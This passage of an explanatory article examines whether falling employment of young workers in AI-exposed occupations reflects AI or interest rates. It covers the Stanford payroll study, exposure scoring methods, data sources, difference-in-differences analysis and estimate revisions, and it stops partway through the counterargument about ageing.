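# Entry-Level Hiring as an Early Indicator of AI Capability at Work

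## What the indicator is and how it is built

Entry-level hiring is the hiring of people at the start of their careers. Since 2025, labour economists have watched it as a possible early indicator of what artificial intelligence (AI) does in real jobs. AI systems can now do part of the work that employers used to give to beginners, so employers who use them may hire fewer beginners. Any drop might appear in hiring records before it appears in total employment or the unemployment rate.

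The best-known version of the indicator comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). The paper uses monthly payroll records for millions of American workers to compare early-career workers (aged 22 to 25) in occupations with high AI exposure to those in other occupations. AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, or is already used for.

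Total employment is slow to reflect a fall in entry-level hiring because young workers are a small group. In November 2022, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard, and a little over half of those jobs were in highly exposed occupations. If a tenth of these exposed jobs vanished, total employment would fall by about 0.4%, roughly what half a year of recent US job growth adds. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Massenkoff and McCrory of the AI company Anthropic, describes a different weakness in the unemployment rate. A graduate who never finds a first job has no previous occupation for a survey to record, and may go back to school instead of counting as unemployed.

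### Why early-career workers might be hit first

The number of people in an age group changes through hires, separations (quits, dismissals and other departures) and birthdays. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, write this as an identity:

employment next quarter = employment now + hires − separations + net ageing into the group

Suppose a company has 100 workers aged 22 to 25, and 40 of them leave the group each year because they quit, are dismissed or turn 26. Hiring 40 a year keeps the group at 100. If the company cuts hiring by a quarter, to 30, the group falls to 90 after a year with no increase in dismissals. If only 12 in every 100 older workers leave each year, the same cut shrinks that group by three per 100. A hiring slowdown therefore shows up first among young workers whatever its cause, which makes the indicator sensitive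 but easy to misread.

Employers can shrink their workforce by freezing hiring, leaving departures unfilled or dismissing people, and only dismissal takes a job away from someone who already has one. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use its Claude models described few layoffs but reduced hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior posts make up a shrinking share of the technical jobs the company hires for, and that the hours worked by its interactive AI agents had grown to six times those of its employees by August. This evidence comes from an AI developer and its customers, so it shows how heavy users adjust better than it shows how common the adjustment is.

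The tasks given to beginners also matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which is found in textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and mentoring. Beginners start with mostly codified knowledge, and employers tend to give them process work that a senior colleague can check, such as a standard letter or a routine piece of code. Language models learn from written material and are good at this kind of work. If a model writes the draft, the senior colleague still checks it, but the employer has less need for the beginner who used to write it.

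If AI brings a novice's output closer to an expert's, novices become better value and employers might instead want more of them. Meng and Chen set out both predictions, but theory alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

### Scoring an occupation

To measure exposure, researchers break each occupation into tasks. Most use O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists roughly 19,000 tasks across about a thousand occupations. They then score the tasks either by what AI could do or by what people already use it for.

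The standard capability score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged, for each task, whether access to a language model could at least halve the time it takes without reducing quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone is enough, 0.5 if someone would first have to build extra software around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with tasks O\*NET marks as core counting twice as much as supplemental ones. Eloundou and colleagues call the halving threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and do not distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one. The Stanford indicator uses the GPT-4 ratings.

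Usage scores are built from real conversations. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used a Claude-based tool to match a million conversations with Claude to the closest O\*NET task. They counted a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. They classified 43% of conversations as automation use, where the user handed the task over, and 57% as complementary use, where the user worked through the task with the model or learned from it.

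Massenkoff and McCrory combined the two approaches in a score called observed exposure. A task counts if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and it appears often enough in Claude's work-related traffic. Full automation counts fully and complementary use counts half. The score is the average across tasks, weighted by the share of working time each takes.

Here is how both scores work out for an invented occupation, a claims assistant at an insurance company:

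| Task | O\*NET status | Capability score | Share of time | Observed Claude use | Usage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to customers | Core | 1 (model alone) | 25% | Common, worker and model draft together | 0.5 |
| Summarise claim files | Core | 1 (model alone) | 20% | Common, worker hands it over | 1 |
| Check claims against company records | Core | 0.5 (needs extra software) | 30% | Too rare to count | 0 |
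| Inspect damaged goods | Core | 0 | 15% | None | 0 |
| Sort paper post | Supplemental | 0 | 10% | None | 0 |

For the capability score, the four core tasks count twice and the supplemental one once, so the weights add up to nine. The score is (2×1 + 2×1 + 2×0.5 + 2×0 + 1×0) / 9 = 5/9, or 0.56. Observed exposure is 0.25×0.5 + 0.20×1 = 0.325. Observed exposure is typically lower than capability. In computer and mathematical occupations, Massenkoff and McCrory found that language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, while Claude's observed use covered 33%.

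Meng and Chen point out that the half weights in the two scores mean different things. A 0.5 in the capability score means that someone still has to build the software, while in observed exposure it means that a person stays involved. The two scores also overlap, because a task that Eloundou and colleagues rated 0 never counts toward observed exposure, however often people use Claude for it.

Any count of "exposed" workers depends on how much credit to give tasks that need software not yet built, which is a judgement. The claims assistant scores 0.44 if these tasks get no credit and 0.67 if they get full credit. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, calculated the effect across the US workforce. With the 2023 ratings, 5.5 million people work in occupations scoring above one half if these tasks get no credit, 36.2 million if they get half credit, and 74.1 million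 if they get full credit.

The hiring indicator is less fragile than such headlines because it uses only the order of occupations. Mouchel and colleagues rescored every task with seven newer models and a 2026 definition of what AI can do. At the usual half weight, their ranking of occupations correlates at 0.92 with the 2023 one. The correlation drops to 0.54 if only unaided tasks count, so the order is not fully reliable either. Some occupations' scores also change substantially, with court reporters falling from 0.96 to 0.21 and market research analysts rising from 0.50 to 0.89.

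The other common complaint is that the 2023 ratings are old. They describe the language models of early 2023, but studies published in 2026 still rely on them. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) objects that policy research keeps using the ratings even as conditions become less like those in which they were made. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) also criticises the scoring as a black box, because nobody can inspect how a rater got from a list of capabilities to a number.

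Usage scores stay current but can misstate an occupation's exposure. Someone who asks Claude about diet is probably not a dietitian. Lawyers may do their AI work in specialised legal products whose usage Anthropic doesn't see. Massenkoff and McCrory had not observed Claude authorising drug refills, although the capability score rates that task fully exposed. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) accepts that capability scores go out of date quickly, but argues against relying on usage alone, because usage understates what AI can do wherever organisations are slow to adopt it.

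Randomly putting some occupations in the wrong group probably does the indicator limited harm, though it makes a real gap between the groups look smaller. Systematic errors, such as marking all office work as exposed, are more serious because the indicator would then also reflect anything else that affects offices.

### From scores to a gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by exposure score and divide them into quintiles. Software developers, accountants, customer service representatives and telemarketers are in the fifth, the most exposed. Chief executives are too, because the score measures how much an occupation overlaps with AI's abilities, not the odds of losing a job. Lawyers and graphic designers are in the fourth quintile, registered nurses and lorry drivers in the third, restaurant cooks in the second, and plumbers and cleaners in the first. On the Stanford dashboard,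 each quintile has about the same number of occupations, but the fifth has 38.3% of the jobs in the sample and the first has 6.4%.

The next step is to place real workers in these groups. ADP, the largest US payroll company, has mapped more than 7,000 job titles to standard occupation codes. The Stanford economists split the workers by age and count each age group in each quintile every month. They then divide each count by the same group's count for November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so every line on the resulting chart equals 1 in that month. Employers did not necessarily change their hiring that month.

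The main measure is the kept-pace gap, the percentage by which employment of young workers in exposed occupations falls short of what it would be if it had grown at the same rate as employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. For example, if young workers' employment rises from 100 to 110 in the three less exposed quintiles of occupations and falls from 100 to 88 in the top two, the gap is 1 − 88/110, or 20%. In the ADP sample, the gap was 19% in June 2026.

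### What each kind of data can see

Payroll records are one of five kinds of data that researchers use for this question, and each has a different hole in it.

| Data | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| ADP sample (payroll) | Job title, age, base pay, arrivals and departures for 3.5 to 5 million workers, monthly | Firms outside ADP; start-ups and firms that closed; almost all firms with fewer than 10 staff; which firms use AI |
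| Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) | Census Bureau counts of jobs, hires, separations and new hires' pay, by industry, state and age | Occupation |
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | Monthly household survey with age, occupation and unemployment | Precision: it reaches few young people in any one occupation |
| Job postings | The vacancies employers advertise | Whether anyone gets the job |
| Online career profiles | Job moves and the names of employers | People who have no profile or do not update it |

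The ADP sample combines age, occupation and monthly timing at a scale the others lack, but it is not a random sample. It includes only firms with an unbroken record over several years, overrepresents larger firms and manufacturers, and has a larger share of workers in highly exposed occupations than the country as a whole. About 30% of its records lack a job title, which the economists fill in from the same worker's earlier or later records where they can.

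The QWI are not limited to one company's clients, but they don't record occupations, so researchers have to score whole industries by their usual mix of staff. A cleaner employed by a bank then counts as working in an exposed industry. The QWI also count hires in more than one way. Someone who starts and leaves within the same quarter is included in all hires and all separations, but not in the hires still employed at the end of the quarter. Meng and Chen show that the choice of measure changes how much of a decline appears to come from hiring, even though the net change in jobs is identical. Studies using these data define early-career workers as those aged 22 to 24 to match the published age bands.

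Unlike any payroll file, the CPS covers the whole population, including people without work. Its samples are small, however, and Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect a difference in unemployment between exposed and unexposed workers only if it were around one percentage point or more.

Postings show what employers say they want, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that generative AI can distort them by leading employers to post vacancies they have less intention of filling. A large advantage of career profiles is that they name the employer, so researchers can check whether a firm that adopted AI then hired fewer juniors. Researchers cannot do this with the ADP records because ADP removes the firms' identities.

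### Separating AI from other causes

A gap between two lines on a chart does not establish what caused it. Researchers usually try to isolate the cause with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. The invented figures below show employment in four groups, with November 2022 set to 100.

| Group | November 2020 | November 2022 | November 2026 |
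|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, exposed occupations | 104 | 100 | 88 |
| Aged 22–25, other occupations | 98 | 100 | 110 |
| Aged 35–49, exposed occupations | 97 | 100 | 106 |
| Aged 35–49, other occupations | 96 | 100 | 108 |

After November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations lost 12 points and other young workers gained 10, a difference-in-differences of −22. This removes anything that hit all young workers alike, such as a weak year for graduates, but not anything that hit exposed occupations at every age, such as a slump in the software business. To remove that too, researchers subtract the same comparison among older workers, here 6 − 8 = −2, which gives a triple difference of −20.

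Meng and Chen use logarithms, which turn the comparison into one of proportions:

R = [log(young, exposed) − log(young, other)] − [log(older, exposed) − log(older, other)]

In the invented figures, R falls from 0 in 2022 to −0.204 in 2026, a relative shortfall of about 18%. A shock that shrinks young and older employment in exposed jobs by the same percentage does not change R. Because R is a relative measure, it can fall while the number of young people in exposed jobs rises, if employment in the other groups changes enough.

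Both methods assume that the groups would have moved in step without AI. The best available check is whether they did so in earlier years. In the table, young workers in exposed occupations fell by 4 points between 2020 and 2022, while other young workers gained 2. If this earlier divergence, or pre-trend, had continued at the same rate, it would account for 12 of the 22 points lost by 2026. But that calculation is a guess. If the earlier fall was a temporary boom unwinding, there was no reason for it to continue, and subtracting it would hide a real effect. The ADP sample also has a pre-trend, centred on the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report it, and it is one reason they call their findings descriptive.

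Even if the indicator has a clean record before 2022, confounders, meaning other causes that affect the same workers at the same time as AI, could still distort it. The triple difference controls for confounders that affect exposed occupations at all ages or young people in all occupations, but not for those that specifically affect young people in exposed occupations. Remote work could be one. If managers became reluctant to hire beginners they couldn't train in person, hiring would fall for young people in desk jobs, which are largely the jobs that score highest for AI exposure.

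## The case that AI is behind the gap

The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* makes the fullest argument that AI explains the shortfall in young employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a gap that appears among young workers but not older ones, comes from fewer hires rather than more departures, and is widest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. Each of these facts has other possible explanations, so the case for AI rests mostly on their combination, which the economists think would be odd if interest rates or remote work were the only cause.

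### The sample and the headline figure

The economists use payroll records of full-time workers under 70 at a balanced panel of firms, meaning those that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Without this restriction, a company that switched payroll providers would look as if it had dismissed its entire staff. The drawback is that firms that last five years tend to do better than firms that don't. Employment in the balanced panel grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% for all US non-farm payrolls. When the economists let firms enter and leave the sample, employment fell by 3.7%, but the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers looked much the same.

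By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and risen by about 10% in the other three. With November 2022 set to 1, the two groups stood at 0.89 and 1.10. The kept-pace gap is then:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19, or 19%

Total employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 1.9%, not 19%. In November 2022, the two most exposed quintiles held about 57% of this group's jobs. An 11% fall there took about 6 points off the group's total employment, and 10% growth in the remaining 43% of jobs added back about 4.

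The gap is much larger than the net loss partly because it counts some people twice. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and five who would have become junior accountants become care assistants instead. The groups now number 95 and 105, a gap of 9.5%, although everyone still has a job. The ADP records cannot show how many people made a switch like this. The economists conclude only that growth in less exposed jobs has not fully offset the losses. Over the same period, employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among workers aged 35 to 40.

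The gap extends beyond a handful of large occupations. Employment of young workers rose in about 60% of occupations in the quintile least exposed to AI and in about 30% of those in the most exposed quintile.

### Older workers and total employment

Older workers in the same occupations serve as a check. In the two most exposed quintiles, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%, roughly as much as employment of young workers in less exposed occupations.

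In the three quintiles of occupations least exposed to AI, employment grew by 5% to 16% depending on the age group, with no clear order by age. A general reluctance to employ people in their early twenties should have held them back in these jobs too.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ran a regression for each age group, comparing employment growth in the quintile of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed. For workers aged 22 to 25, growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed quintile. The difference was 5 points at ages 26 to 30 and 1 point at ages 31 to 34, with no consistent difference at older ages. Only the difference for the youngest group was statistically distinguishable from zero.

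Steady employment among older workers rules out a collapse in demand for whole occupations. It is weaker evidence against a hiring freeze unrelated to AI, because a hiring slowdown shrinks the youngest group first, whatever the cause.

The first of the study's six facts is that there is no sign of widespread job loss from AI. Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile, so citing the study as proof that AI is reducing total employment misreads it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which covers 25,000 firms up to April 2026, shows the same pattern in annual growth rates. Across all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it shrank by 3.8% a year in exposed occupations and grew by 2.0%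 in the least exposed.

### Fewer hires and little change in base pay

To see whether hires or separations account for the gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire whenever a worker appeared on a firm's payroll who wasn't on it the month before, and a separation whenever a worker disappeared from it. They totaled each over twelve months and divided by the number of workers employed a year earlier.

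Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have fallen at every age and exposure level. Among young workers, separation rates fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed. On its own, this would have raised young employment in exposed jobs, but hiring fell even more, so headcount dropped. The economists also found little change in how many workers aged out of the group or moved to occupations in other quintiles.

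When fewer people leave, a firm has fewer posts to refill, so part of the decline in hiring comes from the decline in departures. AI has to explain only the rest. Departures may have risen in some places, however. The economists cite work by the California Policy Lab that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs in that state.

The hiring evidence fits the idea that AI is doing work firms would otherwise have hired people to do. It fits a general hiring slump just as well, so it mainly helps to rule out mass dismissals.

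Pay has moved much less than employment. After adjusting for inflation, the economists found little difference in the growth of base salaries between exposed and less exposed occupations at any age. An average can mislead here. If a firm stops hiring juniors, its remaining young staff are on average more experienced and better paid, which could hide a pay cut. The economists therefore looked at two groups separately:

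- Among workers who stayed with the same firm, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages.
- Among young people who had just been hired, starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure.

Both differences are small beside a gap in employment growth of about 20 percentage points.

Base salary leaves out bonuses, commission, overtime, tips and shares, which are largest in well-paid exposed occupations, so it could miss some of the adjustment in pay. Flat pay is also hard to interpret. If employers want fewer beginners, starting salaries should fall in theory, but employers are often slow to cut pay. The economists also cite an argument by Autor and Thompson that the effect on pay depends on which tasks a technology takes over. Automating the simple parts of a job leaves fewer, more expert workers, who may earn more, while automating the expert parts may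 lower pay. Both could be happening at once and cancelling out.

### How people use AI in each occupation

The study's most direct evidence about AI compares occupations by how people use it. The economists took their data from the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by task and type of use. Automation use includes asking Claude to format a document or pasting in error messages until a program runs. Complementary use includes drafting a marketing plan with Claude over several rounds or asking it for an explanation.

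In the March 2025 data, accountants and receptionists were among the large occupations with the most automation use. Chief executives and registered nurses were among those with the most complementary use.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then ran a regression across more than 600 occupations, relating the change in employment from November 2022 to June 2026 to automation use, complementary use and overall use. Including all three together gives the relationship with each while holding the other two constant. The table gives the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, associated with one extra standard deviation (the typical spread between occupations) of each type of use. The economists ran the regression once with the March 2025 data and again with three later releases combined.

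| Age | Automation use, March 2025 data | Automation use, later data | Complementary use, March 2025 data | Complementary use, later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | −8.4 | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | −4.1 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | −1.8 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | −1.8 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | −0.4 | +1.5 | +1.4 |

Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 points lower in the first data set and 8 points lower in the second in occupations with one standard deviation more automation use. The relationship weakens steadily with age. Complementary use has no statistically significant relationship with young workers' employment in either data set, but it has a small positive relationship with employment among workers over 40. Once the regression includes the type of use, overall use has no significant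 relationship with young workers' employment either.

This result is harder than the headline gap to explain without AI. Higher interest rates might well hurt office jobs, but there is no obvious reason they would hurt young people most in the offices where Claude users hand over whole tasks.

This evidence has weaknesses, though. Occupations with little complementary use are mostly ones where hardly anyone uses Claude at all. In the lowest of the five groups, the average occupation accounts for only 0.01% of conversations. Automation use also tends to be high where overall use is high. The economists got similar charts after dropping occupations with little Claude use, which partly addresses this problem.

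A harder problem is that work people can hand to a chatbot in a single request may also be work that employers can send abroad or automate with ordinary software. Employers have been able to do both with receptionists' and bookkeepers' tasks for years. The usage data also come from 2025 and 2026, after the decline in young employment had begun, and they describe Claude users in general, not the firms in the ADP sample.

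The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard repeats the comparison with newer usage data. The lab reports that employment of young workers falls, or grows less, in occupations where automation makes up a larger share of AI use, and that there is no clear pattern for complementary use. These results show that the finding has lasted, but they are not independent support for it because they come from largely the same payroll data.

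### Why beginners

The economists attribute the age pattern to beginners' reliance on codified knowledge. They add that AI may make experienced workers' tacit knowledge more valuable by taking over the routine work around it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave a fuller version of this argument in November 2025, drawing on two theoretical papers. Ide's paper is about how much work one experienced person can direct, known as the span of control. If AI widens it, a firm can produce the same amount with fewer juniors. Garicano and Rayo's paper is about the incentive to train. A firm that trains a beginner may lose that person to a competitor, so it gets only part of the benefit.

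In a hypothetical example, a trainee costs a firm $60,000 a year. The trainee's routine work is worth $45,000, and the firm expects another $25,000 of later benefit after allowing for the chance that the trainee leaves. The total is $70,000, so the firm hires. If AI can then do the same routine work for $20,000, the firm will value the trainee's routine work at no more than that. The total drops to $45,000 at most, and the firm stops hiring, even though the trainee would have become just as skilled as before. Under these assumptions, AI can end entry-level hiring without matching an experienced worker, as long as it does trainees' routine work cheaply enough.

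To test the knowledge argument, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, read the descriptions of 7,514 job titles and score each from 1 to 10 for reliance on codified knowledge, and separately for reliance on tacit knowledge. They averaged the scores by occupation and split the occupations into high and low on each scale. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and employment of older workers grew faster in occupations with high tacit scores.

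When the economists controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the codified pattern was no longer statistically significant, while the tacit pattern for experienced workers remained. This seriously weakens the argument about beginners, because occupations that depend on book learning mostly employ graduates, so anything else that hurt graduates would produce the same result. The economists reply that formal education may be the route through which AI affects work. Both explanations are possible, and the payroll data can't show which is right.

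### Technology jobs, other scores and state differences

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back in 2022 and 2023. They employ many young people in occupations exposed to AI, so their cutbacks could explain the whole gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by leaving them out. In the panel that starts in 2021, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew 19.3 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference is 19.0 points without computer occupations and 16.6 points without technology firms.

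The same test weakens the explanation that a tax change caused the gap. In 2022, US companies lost the ability to deduct research spending, including software development costs, in the year they spent it. That may have discouraged hiring of developers, but it would not explain a gap that is nearly as wide when technology firms are excluded.

Software is still one of the clearest cases. According to the November 2025 version of the study, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak by September 2025, while employment of older developers grew. Employment of young customer service workers declined similarly. Among health aides, whose work scores low on AI exposure, employment grew faster for young workers than for older ones.

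The gap might also appear only under one way of scoring occupations, so the economists repeated the analysis with five other exposure scores. One, from 2018, rates tasks by how suitable they are for machine learning. Three come from an index of the overlap between AI and human abilities, which has separate versions for language modelling and image generation. The fifth uses conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. With each score, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed quintile and grew in the least exposed.

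This agreement is limited evidence that AI is behind the gap. A score built around image generation has little to do with what ChatGPT could do in 2023, and the 2018 score predates ChatGPT by four years. If they predict the decline about as well as a score designed for language models, a likely reason is that all of them rank desk jobs near the top. The gap does not depend on the details of one rating, but it could still reflect something that happened to desk jobs in general.

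The decline also varies by place. The economists divided the states into four tiers by their residents' use of Claude relative to the size of the labour force. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19% in the highest tier and fell least in the lowest. By region, it fell by 21% in the West, 13% in the North-east, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South.

If AI is the cause, it should produce this pattern. But the states that use AI most may also differ from other states in their industries and in how badly the post-pandemic slowdown hit them. Comparing states is therefore a poor substitute for comparing firms, which isn't possible here because the ADP records are anonymous.

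Young women have had a steeper average decline since 2022 than young men. About 66% of women aged 22 to 25 in the sample worked in the two most exposed quintiles that year, compared with 51% of men. The economists attribute this to the occupations women work in. Men in the most exposed quintile are more likely than women to be in technical jobs such as software development.

Adjusting for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates or for remote work changes the estimate only slightly, while adjusting for education cuts it roughly in half.

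### How the estimate has changed since 2025

The economists have published three versions of the study, each with a larger headline number than the last. The numbers do not all measure the same thing, so the increase does not necessarily show a steady worsening.

| Version | Data up to | Headline | How they calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Comparison within firms |
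| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Comparison within firms |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Kept-pace gap |

The first two headlines used firm-time effects, which are statistical controls that remove changes affecting a whole firm in a given month. Suppose a company has 50 young workers in exposed jobs and 50 in the least exposed jobs. If it loses a big contract and each group shrinks to 40, the firm-time effect accounts for the whole change, so the estimated effect of exposure is zero. If only the exposed group shrinks to 40, the estimate is log(40/50) = −0.22, or −22 log points, which is a 20% fall. The regression estimates this difference across all the firms, after allowing for each firm's usual mix of staff.

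Comparing workers within the same firm avoids mistaking setbacks at firms with many exposed workers for effects of AI. But it can also miss some real effects. For example, if AI caused companies that rely on exposed work to shrink as a whole while others grew, the comparison would not show it. The regression also compares the most exposed quintile with the least exposed, whereas the kept-pace gap compares the top two quintiles with the other three.

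In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a decline of 15 log points, or about 14%, alongside the 16% headline. The 16% figure is the same gap, measured by how far employment in the least exposed occupations had moved ahead of employment in the most exposed.

On the kept-pace measure, used for both dates, the gap grew from 15% in the July 2025 data to 19% in June 2026. The economists had already published their claim, so the later data are a useful test of it. If the first result had been a chance fluctuation or a brief dip, the gap should have stopped growing or begun to close over those eleven months, but it kept growing. Any slow-moving cause could explain that growth, however, so it doesn't show that AI is responsible.

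The within-firm estimates have not held up as well. For the 2026 revision, the economists made two repairs to their data. They improved the table that matches ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores, and they began filling in missing job titles. Both changes altered which workers count as exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report how the within-firm estimates for workers aged 22 to 25 moved, in log points relative to the least exposed quintile:

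| Version | Firms included | Most exposed quintile | Fourth quintile |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | At least ten young workers every month | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026 | At least ten young workers every month | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026 | Almost no minimum size | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no difference. With the same rules for choosing firms, the estimate for the most exposed quintile has more than halved since 2025 and could now be due to chance. The estimate for the fourth quintile is stable.

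That order is a problem for the AI explanation, because if AI were driving the decline in proportion to exposure, the decline in the most exposed occupations should be at least as large as in the next group. One possible explanation is that raters often disagree about which of the two quintiles an occupation belongs in. The combined evidence still points to a fall within firms, but a smaller and less certain one than the 2025 headlines suggested.

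How the economists handle missing job titles also affects the simple figures. In the main analysis, employment among young workers in the most exposed quintile had fallen by 12% by June 2026. Leaving out workers whose job titles are missing reduces the decline to 8%, a third smaller. Outside researchers can download occupation-level results and ask for the code, but they can't check the payroll records, which are confidential.

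Changing the headline figure was probably a sensible response to these problems, since the kept-pace gap involves fewer modelling choices and is easier to follow from month to month. As a result, though, the best-known number no longer adjusts for anything that happens to particular firms or industries.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* continues the series on the premise that some groups of workers can give an early sign of where the wider economy is heading. The evidence so far has not borne this out. Young workers in exposed jobs have been losing ground for more than three years, but the Lab's June 2026 research note found only muted signs of a similar pattern among workers up to age 34. The gap may spread later or stay among beginners.

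Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) do not claim to have estimated AI's effect. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they write of whether AI is causing the changes: "We cannot yet answer that question definitively." They think AI may be playing a meaningful part, chiefly because the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked and because it varies with automation use and age. They count three findings against this: the result weakens after adjusting for education, the groups began to differ before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample. They also name pandemic disruption to schooling and the spread of remote work as plausible contributors.

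## The case for interest rates and a general hiring slump

In March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US Federal Reserve began its most aggressive interest-rate rises in forty years, taking its main rate from near zero to above 5% by the summer of 2023. Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that these rises are the most plausible reason young workers in exposed occupations fell behind. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in the answer, but much of the argument is arithmetic that anyone can check.

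Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis make a related case that depends less on interest rates. They argue that employers have nearly stopped both hiring and firing, so people who have jobs tend to keep them while others struggle to find work.

### How higher rates reach beginners

Higher interest rates make borrowing for expansion more expensive and reduce the present value of future income. The second effect matters for entry-level hiring because employers pay to recruit and train beginners up front and earn the money back over several years.

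Higher interest rates can stop a firm from hiring beginners but not experienced workers, even if AI plays no part. Suppose a firm spends $30,000 on recruiting and training a graduate, who then brings in $11,000 a year more than their salary for three years. At an interest rate of 2%, that extra income is worth about $31,700 today, so the firm hires the graduate. At 7%, it is worth about $28,900, so the firm doesn't. An experienced recruit who costs $10,000 to find and brings in $11,000 more than their salary within a year is worth hiring at either rate.

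A general hiring slump could explain why the young do worse than the old. To explain why the young do worse in exposed jobs, Iscenko and Curto Millet look at which sectors those jobs are in. In 2023 Census data, about 38% of workers in the top exposure quintile worked in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the lowest quintile. They regard these sectors as among the most sensitive to the cost of capital and to economic uncertainty. A software company that spends investors' money for years before making a profit probably suffers more from high rates than a care home. Iscenko and Curto Millet add that postings in exposed occupations also fell further than others in early 2020, before generative AI could have affected them.

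Employment by sector partly supports this. *Class of 2026*, by the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, shows that between 2023 and 2026 employment fell by 8.5% in information, 1.8% in professional and business services and 0.2% in finance. It grew by 11% in private education and health and by 3.3% in leisure and hospitality.

Hiring rates fit the argument less well. The Economic Policy Institute found that hiring fell less in the industries where young graduates tend to work than in the economy as a whole, and fell most in leisure and hospitality. Restaurants and hotels have many of the jobs least exposed to AI, so if a fall in hiring were enough to reduce young people's employment, these businesses should have lost young workers too. The institute attributes the problem to weak hiring everywhere, not to a structural change such as AI. But industry totals combine junior and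 senior staff, so they could hide a drop in entry-level hiring.

The sector argument also does not cover the 62% of highly exposed workers employed in other sectors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap nearly as large after removing technology firms, but they kept finance and most professional services in the sample.

### Junior and senior vacancies

If AI were replacing beginners, employers should advertise fewer junior jobs while continuing to look for senior people. Iscenko and Curto Millet tested this with more than 238 million US job postings from September 2019 to August 2025. The postings came from Lightcast, which collects them from websites and labels each one junior, intermediate or senior based on its title and description.

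In the most exposed occupations, junior and senior postings fell roughly in parallel after a peak in spring 2022, and the junior ones stabilised sooner. This is the essay's most direct evidence against the AI explanation, because a technology that does beginners' work should not reduce demand for their supervisors at the same pace.

A junior vacancy may not go to a beginner, though. *The Capability Transfer* reports that on the job site Indeed in May 2026, 30% of applications for entry-level jobs came from people with at least ten years' experience and 76% from people with at least three. Employers could therefore keep advertising junior posts while hiring fewer people in their early twenties. This could happen without AI, because experienced workers also apply for lower-level jobs when better ones are scarce.

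The parallel may also have ended since August 2025. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites Indeed figures in which entry-level postings fell by 7.5% over the year to May 2026, while senior postings rose by 14.7%. These figures cover the whole US job market, not only exposed occupations, and Indeed and Lightcast may define seniority differently. Still, a general shortage of vacancies does not easily explain a rise in senior postings.

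### The arithmetic of ageing

Iscenko and Curto Millet still have to explain how employment could fall only among the young if employers cut junior and senior hiring alike. They argue that workers leave the youngest age group as they grow older, and when hiring slows, fewer new workers replace them.

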